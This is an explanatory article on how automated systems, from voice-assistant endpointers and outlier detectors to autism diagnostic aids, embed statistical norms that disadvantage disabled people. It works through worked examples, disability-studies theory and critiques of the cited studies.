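# Algorithmic Disability Encounters: How Automated Systems Embed Assumptions About Disabled Bodies and Minds

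## Disability, automated systems and what happens when they meet

Algorithmic disability encounters occur when disabled people use automated systems or are subject to their decisions. Software transcribes speech, scores job applications, converts care needs into hours of home help and picks which videos people see. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, and much of it now follows patterns extracted from past data. Both kinds contain assumptions about how people usually talk, move, look and behave, and disabled people often don't fit them. Researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), disability studies and AI ethics have documented serious harm, but also disabled people who rely on the same kinds of system to get through the day.

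### A voice assistant that stops too soon

When a person who stutters asks a smart speaker for a song and gets stuck on a word, the device may stop recording before the end of the request. Stuttering affects roughly 1% of people and can involve repeated sounds, stretched sounds or blocks, which are halts, sometimes silent, in the middle of speech. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Apple, surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter. Twenty-five said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. One said that the device treated any hesitation as the end of the request, which made them feel they had to rush, and rushing made the stutter worse.

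The complaint has persisted through several generations of speech technology. In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and found that about 42% used no voice-based AI tools. Those who did use them repeatedly described assistants that stop listening during a block or a long pause. The researchers recruited this small sample largely through speech therapists, so the survey cannot show how common avoidance is among everyone who stutters, but the reason participants gave closely matches the earlier survey.

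### Deficit, barrier or misfit

Disability studies has two established explanations for a failure like this, and they suggest different remedies. The medical model treats disability as a deficit in the individual's body or mind, so the stutter causes the failure and speech therapy is the natural response. The social model holds that barriers in people's surroundings and institutions disable them, so the failure occurs because the device doesn't wait long enough, and the manufacturer should change it.

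Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019) presented both models to AI researchers in *Disability, Bias, and AI*. They define ableism as discrimination in favour of non-disabled people or against disabled people. The word also covers the underlying attitude that non-disabled ways of moving, sensing, thinking and communicating are the standard and others are lesser. Ableism can be unintentional. For example, an engineer who has tested a product only on fluent speakers can build in this standard without thinking about stuttering.

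Whittaker and colleagues, citing the disability scholar Alison Kafer, report the objection that the two models are hard to tell apart in practice and that strict versions of the social model play down things like chronic pain. The Apple survey supports this with a milder example. Thirteen of the 59 respondents familiar with voice assistants said that the physical effort of speaking kept them from using the assistants more, and a few expected to keep typing even if the software understood them perfectly. A device that gave users more time to speak would remove a barrier for many of these people but make little difference to others.

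Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, an American disability scholar, uses the term "misfit" for a mismatch between a body and its surroundings. As with a square peg and a round hole, the problem lies in the combination, not in either one alone. A wheelchair user misfits at a flight of stairs and fits in front of a lift. The concept describes a particular body in a particular place instead of a generic disabled person, and it allows for change over time. That suits stuttering well, since 40 of the 61 people in the Apple survey said their speech varied from day to day. It also explains why a design change can end a misfit without any change in the speaker. For example, some phones let users hold down a button while talking and release it when they finish. All 27 respondents who had a device with this function rated it useful or better.

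The encounter is a better unit of study than the person or the software, because neither a recording of the voice nor the code is enough to establish what went wrong. *Cripping AI* (2026) points out that a person who stutters can sound fluent by replacing every word that would cause a block, and that a speaker who pauses on purpose can sound as if they stutter.

The word "encounter" misleadingly suggests that two parties meet on equal terms. The owner of a smart speaker can put it in a drawer, but someone whose benefits depend on an automated assessment has no such option. *Who's in Charge?* (Gibson and Williams, 2022) distinguishes disabled people who use technology for their own goals from those who are subject to it as sources of data for someone else's. The title comes from Roland Johnson, who survived a Pennsylvania state institution in the 1950s and 1960s and later went around asking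 other disabled people whether they or the staff were in charge of their lives. How well a system fits a person is a separate question from who controls it, since a system can work smoothly for someone who never agreed to it.

### How a learning system is built

The component that fails during a block is the endpointer, a model that estimates whether the speaker has finished. A model here is software with many adjustable numbers. Developers collect examples, called training data, and give each one a label, the answer the model should learn to reproduce. For an endpointer, the label marks the point where the speaker actually finished. Training then adjusts the numbers automatically until the model's answers match the labels as closely as it can make them.

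The model works from features, the measurable properties of each example. Lea and colleagues describe an endpointer that uses sound cues, such as the length of the silence so far, and word cues, such as the chance that the latest word is the last one. The device cannot measure whether the speaker has nothing more to say, so it uses silence as a proxy, which works well for fluent speakers but badly during a block.

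For each short slice of time t, the model outputs a likelihood p(t) that the request is complete. The device stops listening as soon as p(t) exceeds a threshold, τ, that someone has to choose. If it stops while the person is still talking, it has produced a false positive. A higher τ gives fewer false positives but a longer wait after every request, and no setting eliminates both problems.

The developers of the Apple system had trained its endpointer on speech from the general population and set the threshold τ so that it cut off 3% of that population's requests. The researchers then ran it on about 5,400 recordings from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter. It cut off 23.8% of the recordings, and more than half for seven of the 41 speakers. Next, the researchers recalculated only the threshold, each time aiming for a 3% cutoff rate among a separate group of people who stutter, and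 tested the new values on the same 41 speakers.

| Speakers used to set the threshold | Requests cut off | Median wait after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| People with a mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| People with a moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| People with a severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

Most of the harm came from the threshold τ and the group of people the developers had used to choose it. That group supplied the norm, the typical case around which a system is built. The training data and the choice of silence as a feature favoured the same group, but a new threshold made up for much of their effect. The participants recorded themselves in quiet rooms, so the results might be worse in a kitchen with the radio on. If a manufacturer raised τ for all customers, most of them would probably wait more than a second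 longer each time, so any dispute over the length of the wait is also about whose convenience counts.

Developers face a similar choice when they label stuttered speech, because speech-to-text software needs a correct transcript to learn from. In the survey by Toyin and colleagues, speech therapists preferred transcripts that keep every repetition, which they use for assessment, while people who stutter generally preferred the sentence they had meant to say. Both groups have good reasons, and the developer's choice of label determines whom the software serves best.

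### Classifying, recognising, deciding, generating, ranking

Automated systems do different things to people, so they go wrong in different ways. The following illustrations come from *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025), a systematic review of the research on harm.

Classification systems put items into categories. Several filters for abusive language, for example, have rated sentences that mention disability, especially mental illness, as more toxic than similar sentences that do not. Recognition systems match a signal to a word, a face or an object. One wheelchair user found that the face login on a Windows computer failed on them but worked on their cat, and that it usually worked on them if they got out of the chair and onto the floor. Both tasks have right answers, so a tester can count the mistakes.

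Errors are harder to count in the other kinds of system. Systems that decide attach a consequence to an output, for example by helping to settle who is eligible for a benefit, and they can apply a poor rule without making a mistake. Systems that generate produce new text or images. When a user asked a chatbot why Tom, a character in its story, could not play basketball, it answered that he was in a wheelchair. The answer wrongly implies that wheelchair users cannot play basketball, but there was no single correct story to compare it with. Systems that rank put people or their work in order. Gig platforms may lower the rating of a worker who turns down a task because it is inaccessible, and the worker may see only that they are getting fewer offers.

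A single product often runs several automated systems in sequence. In a voice assistant, an endpointer classifies the user's speech at each moment as finished or unfinished, a speech recogniser converts it to words, another model infers what the user wants, and a final component selects an action. An early error carries through to the later steps, so the user hears "sorry, I didn't get that" without knowing which part failed.

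### From a list of harms to a paradox

*Disability, Bias, and AI* was an early attempt to state the problem across all these kinds of system. It grew out of a March 2019 workshop that the AI Now Institute at New York University organised with the university's Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft. Until then, research on bias in AI had concentrated on race and gender. Whittaker and colleagues argued that disability could not be treated as one more category to balance, because it takes so many forms, comes and goes within one life, and depends on the surroundings. They asked what standards of "normal" particular systems enforce and how being treated as an outlier harms a person. They offered research questions more than findings, and their evidence was thin in places.

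Wang and colleagues reviewed the research published since. In January 2024 they searched the main digital library of computing research for papers from 2019 to 2023 that dealt with disability, algorithms or AI, and harm or bias, and added a few sources from elsewhere. They kept 76 of the 423 publications. From these they picked out passages where a disabled participant or a researcher linked an automated system to harm, and sorted them into the five categories of an existing scheme. Representational harms are stereotypes and erasure, and allocative harms are lost jobs, services or money. Quality-of-service harms arise when a product works worse for some people. Interpersonal harms include lost privacy, control or health, and societal harms affect culture, information and politics. They found 175 instances of harm and grouped them into 48 patterns.

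Each instance in this count is a passage in a paper. Some passages describe a real product failing a real person, while others concern research prototypes or scenarios that an author thought likely, and the reviewers recorded which was which. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how often these harms occur. Allocative harms make up only about 10% of the instances, and interpersonal harms more than a third (61 of 175). The reviewers attribute this partly to their choice of venues, which favour studies of individual users. People can easily tell a researcher that a camera failed to detect them, but it is much harder to report that a scoring system denied them a job interview, since they may not know it happened.

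Three of the patterns were missing from the general scheme, and the reviewers consider them specific to disability:

- Users with sensory disabilities often cannot check what a system tells them. A blind person whose software mistakes a stranger for a friend may hug the stranger. Explanation features meant to help users catch errors often work by highlighting part of the image.
- Institutions adopt assistive technology too early, or force it on people, because it is cheap. If an organisation replaces human sign language interpreters with poor automatic translation, it can appear to provide access while Deaf people lose the support they had.
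- Systems lend authority to the medical model. Software that detects "abnormal" behaviour, or that promises to solve disability, presents it as a defect by virtue of its purpose.

The first two are concrete enough for an outsider to test. The third is an interpretation, and how persuasive it is depends on how far the reader rejects the medical model. A person with chronic pain who wants a better diagnostic tool may see much less harm here than the reviewers do. The categories are also somewhat loose, since the review places the inability to check output under quality of service in one part and under interpersonal harm in another.

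The review's coverage is uneven. Seventy-two of the 76 papers came from one professional society's computing venues, about a third mentioned blind people or people with low vision, and few dealt with motor, learning or cognitive disabilities. The review period ends just as general-purpose chatbots were reaching the public. Wang and colleagues also concede that a review of harm tends to portray disabled people as passive recipients and leaves out how they use these systems to their own advantage.

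That missing half is central to *The Three Praxes Framework*, in which Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) named these encounters. They mapped research on social accessibility, the study of disability and assistive technology in social settings. They searched eleven computing venues from 2011 to mid-2025 and got 8,731 hits for terms related to disability. Adding terms such as "stigma" and "identity" cut these to 1,599, and a manual check of titles and abstracts left 605. The first author then chose 90 for their theoretical richness, read them closely and sorted their ideas into six areas of inquiry. Five concern communication, making things, sharing the work of access, research methods, and identity. The sixth, "Algorithmic Disability Encounters", is distinguished by the paradox that disabled people rely on automated systems that also perpetuate ableist harm.

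The clearest example comes from neurodivergent people (a term that includes autistic people and people with ADHD) who described generative AI as a means of survival that helped them draft messages and ration mental energy. They also found that they had to phrase things in ways the system handled well to get good results, which pushed them towards sounding neurotypical. The same tool both helped and harmed them, often in one session, so judging it simply good or bad for disabled people would miss what they reported.

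Jang and colleagues examine both how disabled people get by with automated systems in organisations and on platforms, and the assumptions those systems embed about disabled bodies and minds. They describe their map as one reading, by a team that includes disabled researchers and writes from a commitment to disability justice. It covers only English-language computing research. Because the first author selected the 90 papers for their ideas, the papers document the paradox well as a tension in people's accounts but do not show how many disabled people live with it.

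## The statistical norm and how an unusual body becomes an error

Like statisticians since the 1830s, the developers who tuned Apple's endpointer to the general population measured a large group, found what was usual and built around it. This makes people at the edges of the group look like mistakes, for reasons that come partly from the history of statistics and partly from the arithmetic of machine learning.

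### From the average man to the ranked population

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian trained in mathematics, borrowed his method from astronomy. Astronomers who measure a star's position many times get slightly different answers, most of which fall near the middle of a bell-shaped curve. They take the middle as the best estimate of the true position and treat differences from it as error. Quetelet applied the same reasoning to human measurements in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, first published in French in 1835. He used the mean of each characteristic to define a figure he called the average man. Doctors still use his measure of body size, weight divided by the square of height, as the body mass index.

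The analogy with astronomy is flawed because a star has one true position, so a sighting that disagrees with it is a mistake, but there is no single true height that people fail to reach. Quetelet often called the average man a fiction, according to an interview in the magazine Cabinet (2004), yet he also treated this figure as a standard. In his view, a person with all the average man's qualities would represent "all the greatness, beauty and goodness" possible at that time. *The tyranny of the average*, an essay in the magazine University Affairs, quotes his claim that departures from the average man's proportions "would constitute deformity and disease".

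The disability scholar Lennard Davis uses this episode to explain what disability came to mean. In *Disability, Normality, and Power* (Davis, 2016), he contrasts the norm with the older notion of an ideal body, which belonged to gods. Everyone fell short of the ideal, so doing so did not set anyone apart. Most people are supposed to meet a norm, however, and those who don't become deviants. Davis concludes that the "problem" is the way societies construct normalcy, which produces the disabled person.

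Davis's evidence for the date comes mostly from dictionaries. In English, "normal" meant "perpendicular" until it took on its modern sense around 1840. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because people can have a concept before they have a word for it. He also goes too far when he writes that all phenomena conform to a bell curve. Silences in speech, for example, are mostly short, with a few very long ones.

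Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, found Quetelet's scheme awkward because it treated very tall and very clever people as errors, and he wanted more of them. According to Davis, he dropped the language of error in favour of "normal distribution" and replaced averaging with ranking. He divided people into quarters from lowest to highest, so that the middle person, the median, now stood for mediocrity. Being far from the middle became good at one end and bad at the other, and eugenicists hoped to eliminate the people at the bad end, including deaf and blind people. *Notes on the History of Normality* (2006) also connects Quetelet's and Galton's work to the ranking of people and to eugenics.

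Measuring how bodies vary is harmless in itself. A shoe manufacturer, for example, needs to know how foot sizes are distributed, and this harms nobody until shops stop stocking the rare sizes.

### How minimising average error rebuilds the norm

A learning system can arrive at a norm without anyone believing that the average is good. The training program scores each mismatch between an answer and its label with a number called the loss, and makes the average loss as small as possible. For n examples:

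average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n

Suppose a model must give the same answer for everybody, and each example counts equally in the loss. If the loss is the squared distance between the answer and the truth, the best answer is the mean, which is how Quetelet defined his average man; if it is the plain distance, the best answer is the median, Galton's middle person. If nine people pause for half a second in mid-sentence and a tenth pauses for three seconds, the mean pause is 0.75 seconds and the median is 0.5. A device that waits for either length of time will interrupt the tenth person.

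The effect on a minority can be shown with a hypothetical voice system that has 10,000 users, 100 of whom make long pauses. Its developers are considering two cut-offs for how long the system waits during a pause. An error is either an interruption or, among the other 9,900 users, someone giving up because the wait is too long.

| Silence before the system stops listening | Errors among the 9,900 | Errors among the 100 | Total |
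|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 99 | 60 | 159 |
| Three seconds | 297 | 5 | 302 |

Training selects one second because it produces fewer errors, 159 rather than 302. The overall error rate of 1.6% looks excellent, but the rate among people who make long pauses is 60%.

Which cut-off produces fewer errors depends on the group's share of users, g. The error rate is 0.01(1 − g) + 0.60g with the short cut-off and 0.03(1 − g) + 0.05g with the long one. The two are equal when 0.55g = 0.02(1 − g), so g is about 3.5%. Below that share, training will keep the short cut-off, even if every person who pauses is in the data with a correct label. Collecting twice as many users in the same proportions doesn't change this, because it doubles both error totals, to 318 and 604. People who stutter, at roughly 1% of the population, would be well below the 3.5% threshold.

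The example is crude because it allows only one rule for everyone, and a model that could tell the two groups apart would do better. But other routine steps in development tend to have the same effect. Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, listed several in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018). Developers often discard outliers as noise before training. Even if they keep the outliers, there may be too few people with a given type and severity of disability for the system to find a pattern. Developers also prefer simple models, because complicated ones tend to overfit, meaning they fit the quirks of the training examples and do badly on new ones.

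Testers usually summarise a system's performance as one number across all cases. Common cases dominate that number, so it hides the errors the system makes on unusual ones. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores well on average because it assesses ordinary employment records well, but misjudges a disabled applicant with gaps in their work history.

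Some software treats unusualness itself as grounds for suspicion. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019), a research roadmap by Guo, Kamar and colleagues, discusses outlier detection, the automatic flagging of inputs that differ from the rest. On websites that pay people for small tasks, unusual speed can mark a worker as a spammer. But people who use a screen reader, control a computer through a single switch or read slowly because of dyslexia also work at unusual speeds. Whittaker and colleagues report that platforms like Amazon Mechanical Turk have rejected disabled workers for this reason. The platform treats their honest work as an error because its timing is far from the average.

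### Why disability is harder than most group differences

Sometimes a better data set fixes the problem. When researchers found that face-analysis products made far more errors on Black women than on white men, IBM rebalanced its training data and, Trewin reports, cut the disparity in its own system about tenfold. Trewin doubts that this would work as easily for disability, because it takes many forms and varies in degree.

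Deafness, dyslexia, depression and a tremor have no common pattern in data. Even people with the same diagnosis can differ. Someone blind from birth, for example, may use quite different tools and skills from someone who lost their sight at sixty. People also combine traits, and many combinations are rare. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations, most of which would not appear in any realistic data set. Because disabilities can come and go, a label that was correct when someone recorded it may be wrong when the system uses it.

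Developers often don't know who is disabled. Trewin cites a field experiment in which job applications that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome got 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither was likely to affect performance in the job. People who expect this kind of treatment have good reason not to disclose a disability. Without this information, developers cannot easily calculate the error rate for disabled users, let alone reduce it.

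Race and gender, like disability, are more varied than tick-boxes suggest. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (2021) argues that the assumption of tidy categories is false for every protected group, and especially false for disabled people.

Since 1979, Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University, has been asking people she meets what they need to thrive. She describes the answers as a "human starburst", in which about 80% of needs crowd into the central 20% of the space and the rest scatter across the outer 80%, far from the centre and from each other. In *We Count*, a talk on disability and machine learning, she argued that the only data characteristic disabled people share is their distance from the mean. Methods that compare one bounded group with another therefore miss them.

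The starburst is a useful picture, but the evidence for it is slight. She calls the collection informal and ad hoc, and its proportions are suspiciously close to the 80/20 rule. She also says that predictions are wrong at the edge, but distance from the mean isn't enough to make them wrong. A formula for sleeve length may still work for a very tall person, because it continues to hold as height increases. Predictions fail when the person's data follows a different pattern and the system has had little chance to learn it.

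### The case for more data, and a wheelchair going backwards

The usual response to all this is to collect more data about disabled people. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Systems fail disabled people because the training data contains too few of them.
2. Developers can collect the missing examples.
3. A model trained on the fuller data will handle disabled people correctly.
4. The people who supply the data gain more than they lose.

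Treviranus uses her best-known story to attack the third. In the 2010s she tested models built to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She gave them footage of a friend who pushes a wheelchair backwards. Every model's output was to proceed, which would have meant running the friend over. The developers said they needed more data about people in wheelchairs at intersections, and they added it. When she retested the models, they gave the same outputs with higher confidence. In *The Human Starburst* (2026), an episode of the podcast This is HCD, she added that some developers had oversampled, including a larger share of wheelchair users than there is in the population.

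*Start Your Machine Learning Engines and Race to the Edge!* (Treviranus, 2017) describes why someone might move this way. A friend she calls Adam has cerebral palsy, and he gets about fastest on his own by pushing his wheelchair backwards with his feet while looking over his shoulder, which makes him faster than most pedestrians. People misread him too, and strangers at intersections sometimes grab the chair and push him back to the pavement he came from.

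More data raised the model's confidence, presumably because nearly everyone in the added footage moved forwards. If n cases have all agreed, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule from probability theory, estimates the chance that the next case will match them as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 wheelchair users who move forwards, the estimate is 98%. After 5,000, it is 99.98%. Real driving models are far more complicated, but the same point applies. The developers had supplied better evidence for a generalisation that is true of most wheelchair users but not this one.

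Whittaker and colleagues, who quote the story, go too far when they conclude that "no amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem". Treviranus says the developers added people in wheelchairs, but she doesn't say that any were travelling backwards. Her story shows that adding examples with the right label and the wrong behaviour can make things worse, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a few hundred clips of people moving as her friend does.

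Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, adopted a narrower version in *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The standard defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and holds that proportional representation in the data cannot remedy it. The invented voice system does this kind of harm even though its 100 users appeared in the data in their true proportion. Treviranus chaired the committee that wrote the standard and took part in the Trust Meter project, so these documents are not independent support for her view.

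The story is an anecdote, and the American advocacy group DREDF (the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund) treats it as one. Treviranus names no models and gives no sample sizes or confidence scores, and she dates the test to 2015 in *We Count* but to 2013 in the podcast. The Austin Monitor reported a conference talk in which a Microsoft employee described autonomous vehicles in Toronto running into people in wheelchairs. This is apparently a distorted retelling of the same test, in which no car hit anyone.

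A death in Arizona is firmer evidence that a classifier can fail on unusual road users. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking and pushing a bicycle. Whittaker and colleagues cite reporting on the US investigation, which found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then kept switching its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The system had trouble classifying a person and a bicycle together.

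As for the remaining premises, missing data was the main cause in the IBM case, but the voice example had a 60% error rate with nobody missing from the data. The premise that developers can collect the examples is hard to meet because some disabilities are rare and some people don't disclose theirs. The premise about gains and losses is the most contested. In *The Limits of Representation* (2026), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, disability human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues that disabled people's rarity makes them easy to identify in a data set even after their names are removed. Research has also shown that trained models can sometimes leak personal data. Duell-Piening worries that institutions will require people to disclose disabilities to get essential services, and she questions why they should when there is so little evidence that this information corrects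 bias.

Her objection is strongest against broad data collection without a defined use, and weaker where disabled people choose to contribute recordings to fix a specific failure, as the participants in the Apple study did.

### Which replies work

**Targeted data** means collecting or simulating the particular situations in which a system fails. The best recent result comes from outside disability research. Researchers led by University of Michigan Engineering (2026) trained driving algorithms on simulated data that combined crashes with near misses, which improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at the university's Mcity track. Near misses are rare in ordinary driving data, as are wheelchairs moving backwards, but developers can simulate as many as they want without using anyone's medical history. It's reasonable to expect the same approach to help wheelchair users who move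 unusually, though the Michigan researchers didn't test that. Somebody also has to think of a situation before developers can collect or simulate it, and an engineer who doesn't know Adam would probably never think of the way he crosses a road, though it's obvious to people who know him.

**Reweighting** makes some errors count for more during training. In the voice example, suppose each error in the small group counts w times. The two cut-offs then tie when 99 + 60w = 297 + 5w, which gives w = 3.6, and any higher weight switches the system to the three-second cut-off. Oversampling the group past 3.5% of the training data has the same effect. However, 297 other users then give up waiting. Developers also need to know which examples to weight, and reweighting can't help a person who isn't in the data. Treviranus has tried a related method she calls the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts the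 top off the bell curve so that the model has to learn from the edges. She described it as a very early model and gave no figures to judge it by.

Personal settings do best in the invented example. If the 100 users who need three seconds can choose it and everyone else keeps one second, the total falls to 99 + 5 = 104 errors, fewer than under either rule applied to everyone. The user states a need ("wait longer") and doesn't have to disclose a diagnosis. The strongest measurements still come from the 2023 Apple study, where a threshold chosen for people who stutter removed most of the interruptions. Duell-Piening mentions personalisation as an alternative to classification but doesn't report a trial of it. A setting also works only if the user is willing to change it and the system's owner allows it. A pedestrian cannot adjust a passing car, and a job applicant may not want the employer to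 know that they changed anything.

More general models might make the settings unnecessary. A voice system could learn from a speaker's first few words that this person pauses, and wait. In principle, a driving system could predict where someone is going from their movement over the last second, regardless of how wheelchairs usually move. A flexible model trained to minimise average error can still learn different answers for different people if its inputs distinguish them. Such adaptation is risky because a system that adapts to a speech impairment has in effect inferred one. The 2021 paper on equality and data protection law reports a warning by Trewin and colleagues that specialised speech models become an "ethical minefield" when their use depends on AI inferring that someone is disabled.

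It is unclear whether more general models have solved the wheelchair problem. Treviranus said in August 2026 that developers still hadn't dealt with it, but her judgement rests on a test more than ten years old, and driving systems have improved enormously since. The Trust Meter (May 2026) acknowledges that newer models often improve on known failures, but warns that large general-purpose models can give different answers to nearly identical inputs and accept too wide a range of inputs to test systematically. It calls better data "necessary but not sufficient".

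As a fallback, the Inclusive Design Research Centre proposes an extra component that compares each new case with the training examples and, if it is too different, sends it to a human reviewer before the system acts. The method is close to the outlier detection that penalises slow online workers, so how flagged cases are treated matters more than the flagging itself. The centre also advises testers to report the worst accuracy for any subgroup beside the average, which in the voice example would put 60% next to 1.6%.

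A car cannot wait for a reviewer, so its fallback would have to be slowing down. That might have spared Treviranus's friend, but only if the detector measured unfamiliarity separately from the model's confidence, which was high and rose after the extra training.

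## Labels and who decides what counts as disability in the data

Some ways of correcting for the statistical norm, such as giving certain errors more weight, only work if developers know which people in the data are disabled. No instrument measures disability directly, so developers use an existing record, such as a diagnosis or a benefit payment, as a stand-in. The model learns to predict that record, including its gaps.

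### One person and five records

Nadia is a hypothetical bookkeeper whose hands and knees have swollen up without much warning for six years. In a bad week she can't fasten buttons or climb the stairs to her office, and in a good week she walks to work. Her doctor suspects arthritis but has recorded only "joint pain" while she waits to see a specialist. Whether the data counts Nadia as disabled depends on what it uses as a stand-in for disability.

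| Stand-in | Who supplies it | Is Nadia disabled? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | Her doctor | No | The doctor has recorded a symptom, not a disease |
| Receipt of a disability benefit | A government agency | No | She has a job and never applied |
| Ticked box on a form | Nadia | Yes at the hospital, no at work | She worries about her employer's reaction |
| Score for daily functioning | An assessor | Depends on the week | The questions are about what she can do now |
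| Guess from a video | A stranger paid to label clips | Only if she has her walking stick | The stranger looks for visible signs |

Each entry is reasonable for some purpose. Benefit payments are sensible data for forecasting an agency's spending, but a model trained on them learns to predict who applied and was approved, which is a poor guide to how many people need a lift. The functioning score, which some agencies also use to set care budgets, comes closest to Nadia's situation if the questions cover both good and bad weeks. The ticked box is the only entry she controls, and even there she answers with her employer in mind.

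Gaps in the records can also hide a system's failures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 job applicants are disabled, but the records identify only 100 of them. Software misjudges 10% of those 100, 30% of the 100 missing from the records, and 5% of the non-disabled applicants. The true error rate for disabled applicants is 20%, four times the rate for everyone else. A tester who relies on the records will instead find 10% for disabled applicants and 7.8% for everyone else, because the people the software misjudges most often are counted as non-disabled.

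### How the definition shapes the system

Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *Definition drives design* that the choice of stand-in often follows from an earlier choice about what disability is. Besides the medical and social models, they use Alison Kafer's relational model, in which disability arises in relationships between people and can be a shared political identity. The same person can count as disabled under one model and not another. Someone with a diagnosis of chronic pain may meet the medical criteria but, with good medication and support, face few barriers. Someone with severe arthritis may struggle wherever they have to move around a lot but lack a diagnosis that qualifies them for help, which is roughly Nadia's position.

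Newman-Griffis and colleagues identify four decisions that developers make at the start of a project and illustrate them with two hypothetical tools, one for health care and one for benefit claims. The first decision is scope, meaning what the tool should look for and where people will use it. For a tool that picks out the key points in a patient's notes, developers who define disability medically would look for findings and treatments in a family doctor's records. Those using a social definition would find occupational therapy records more useful, because they are looking for obstacles and limits on activity. Those using a relational model would look for the people and services recorded in a social worker's file.

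Newman-Griffis and colleagues want developers who are choosing data to ask whom it covers, who recorded it and what it is a proxy for. Their example is a population of people with spinal cord injuries who use mobility aids such as wheelchairs. If an agency records dropped kerbs and stair-only entrances only for people who already receive benefits, it will have no such information for first-time claimants. If clinicians record patients' priorities by asking set questions, the answers may differ from what patients would have volunteered. Physical therapists may group patients by how intensive a treatment they think would help, and a developer who uses these groups as labels adopts a medical judgement, perhaps without noticing.

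The intended use of the software affects which mistakes developers should tolerate. Software that gathers evidence for a person assessing benefits claims should include too much rather than too little, because the assessor can skip an irrelevant page more easily than notice a missing one. Researchers selecting people for a population study might prefer to leave out doubtful cases.

The last decision is the operational definition, the procedure that turns the data into an output. For the benefits tool, Newman-Griffis and colleagues sketch a definition for each model.

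| Definition of disability | What the software looks for | How it informs the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Descriptions of impairments in medical reports | Matches the evidence to the criteria in the regulations |
| Social | Barriers to work and daily life | Links the barriers to a need for extra money |
| Relational | Services and support that the person has or lacks | Identifies gaps that money could fill |

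These are thought experiments. Nobody built the tools or compared their results, and Newman-Griffis and colleagues knew of no AI system designed explicitly on the relational model. "Drives" is also a little strong, because the available data can shape the definition too. Diagnosis codes are plentiful, so a developer may start with them and end up with the medical model by default. A benefits agency has even less freedom. If its regulations list only medical criteria, an assessor can't award anything for evidence about stairs. Newman-Griffis and colleagues accept that missing data or a funder's own definition can rule out the alternatives. In those cases, a better-designed tool won't help much until somebody changes the records or the rules.

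### Training software to detect autism

In autism data, the label is a clinician's judgement about behaviour. Clinicians observe a child, question the parents and compare what they find with the criteria in the DSM, the American psychiatric manual. In *Condition Critical*, an essay in the online magazine Real Life, the autistic technology researcher Os Keyes contrasts this with lung cancer, where a tumour is either malignant or not. An autism classifier learns what clinicians concluded under the criteria of the time.

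Canvas Dx, made by Cognoa, was the first such tool authorised in the United States. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* (2025) reports that Cognoa's initial research found that 7 of the 93 items in a standard diagnostic interview were enough to classify autism with 99.9% accuracy, and that ten or fewer of the 29 items in a standard observation session gave 97%. These figures are less impressive than they look because clinicians use the same interview and observation to reach a diagnosis, so the model was largely predicting their conclusion from part of the evidence for it.

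For Cognoa's autism diagnosis product, a parent spends about five minutes on a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos for an analyst to score, and a clinician completes a ten-minute questionnaire, according to *Digital Mental Health* (2026), a review of authorised products. The model runs the answers through a long series of small decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The model then produces a number, which means "positive" above an upper threshold, "negative" below a lower one, and no result in between, according to a copy of the regulator's 2021 summary on the website Innolitics. Cognoa developed the model from the records of thousands of children who had either an autism diagnosis or confirmation that they were not autistic, as the developers report in *Using Artificial Intelligence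 to Support Efficient and Early Autism Diagnosis*.

The trial figures below come from FDA (2025), the US medical device regulator's clearance summary. The trial compared the tool's results with a review by three specialists. The figures for clinical use come from a later study of 254 children, which *Digital Mental Health* and the *Systematic Review of Autism in Women* (2026) both summarise.

| | Trial (425 children) | Clinical use (254 children) |
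|---|---|---|
| Children who got a definite result | 31.8% | 63.0% |
| Positive results that were correct | 80.8% | 92.4% |
| Negative results that were correct | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| Sensitivity (autistic children flagged) | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Specificity (other children cleared) | 78.9% | 81.6% |

Sensitivity and specificity leave out the children who got no result. About 123 children in the trial were autistic (29% of 425). Cognoa's device gave 64 of them an answer and flagged 63, so it identified about half of the autistic children. Withholding an answer is sensible for a diagnostic aid, and Cognoa adjusted the thresholds in 2023 to give more children a result. But a family reading "98% sensitivity" could easily expect the device to identify nearly every autistic child.

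The rise in correct positives from 81% to 92% also needs care. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of autistic children among those who get an answer, then

share of positives that are correct = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

In the trial, 47% of the children who got an answer were autistic (π), and the published figures for clinical use imply that about 69% were. With π at 69% and the trial's own sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives 91% of positives correct, so nearly all of the improvement came from the mix of children. The same device would do much worse as a general screening test. If only 10% of the children who got an answer were autistic, about a third of the positives would be correct.

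The FDA cleared the tool only as an aid to diagnosis, for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parents or clinicians were already worried about their development. None of these figures apply to teenagers or adults.

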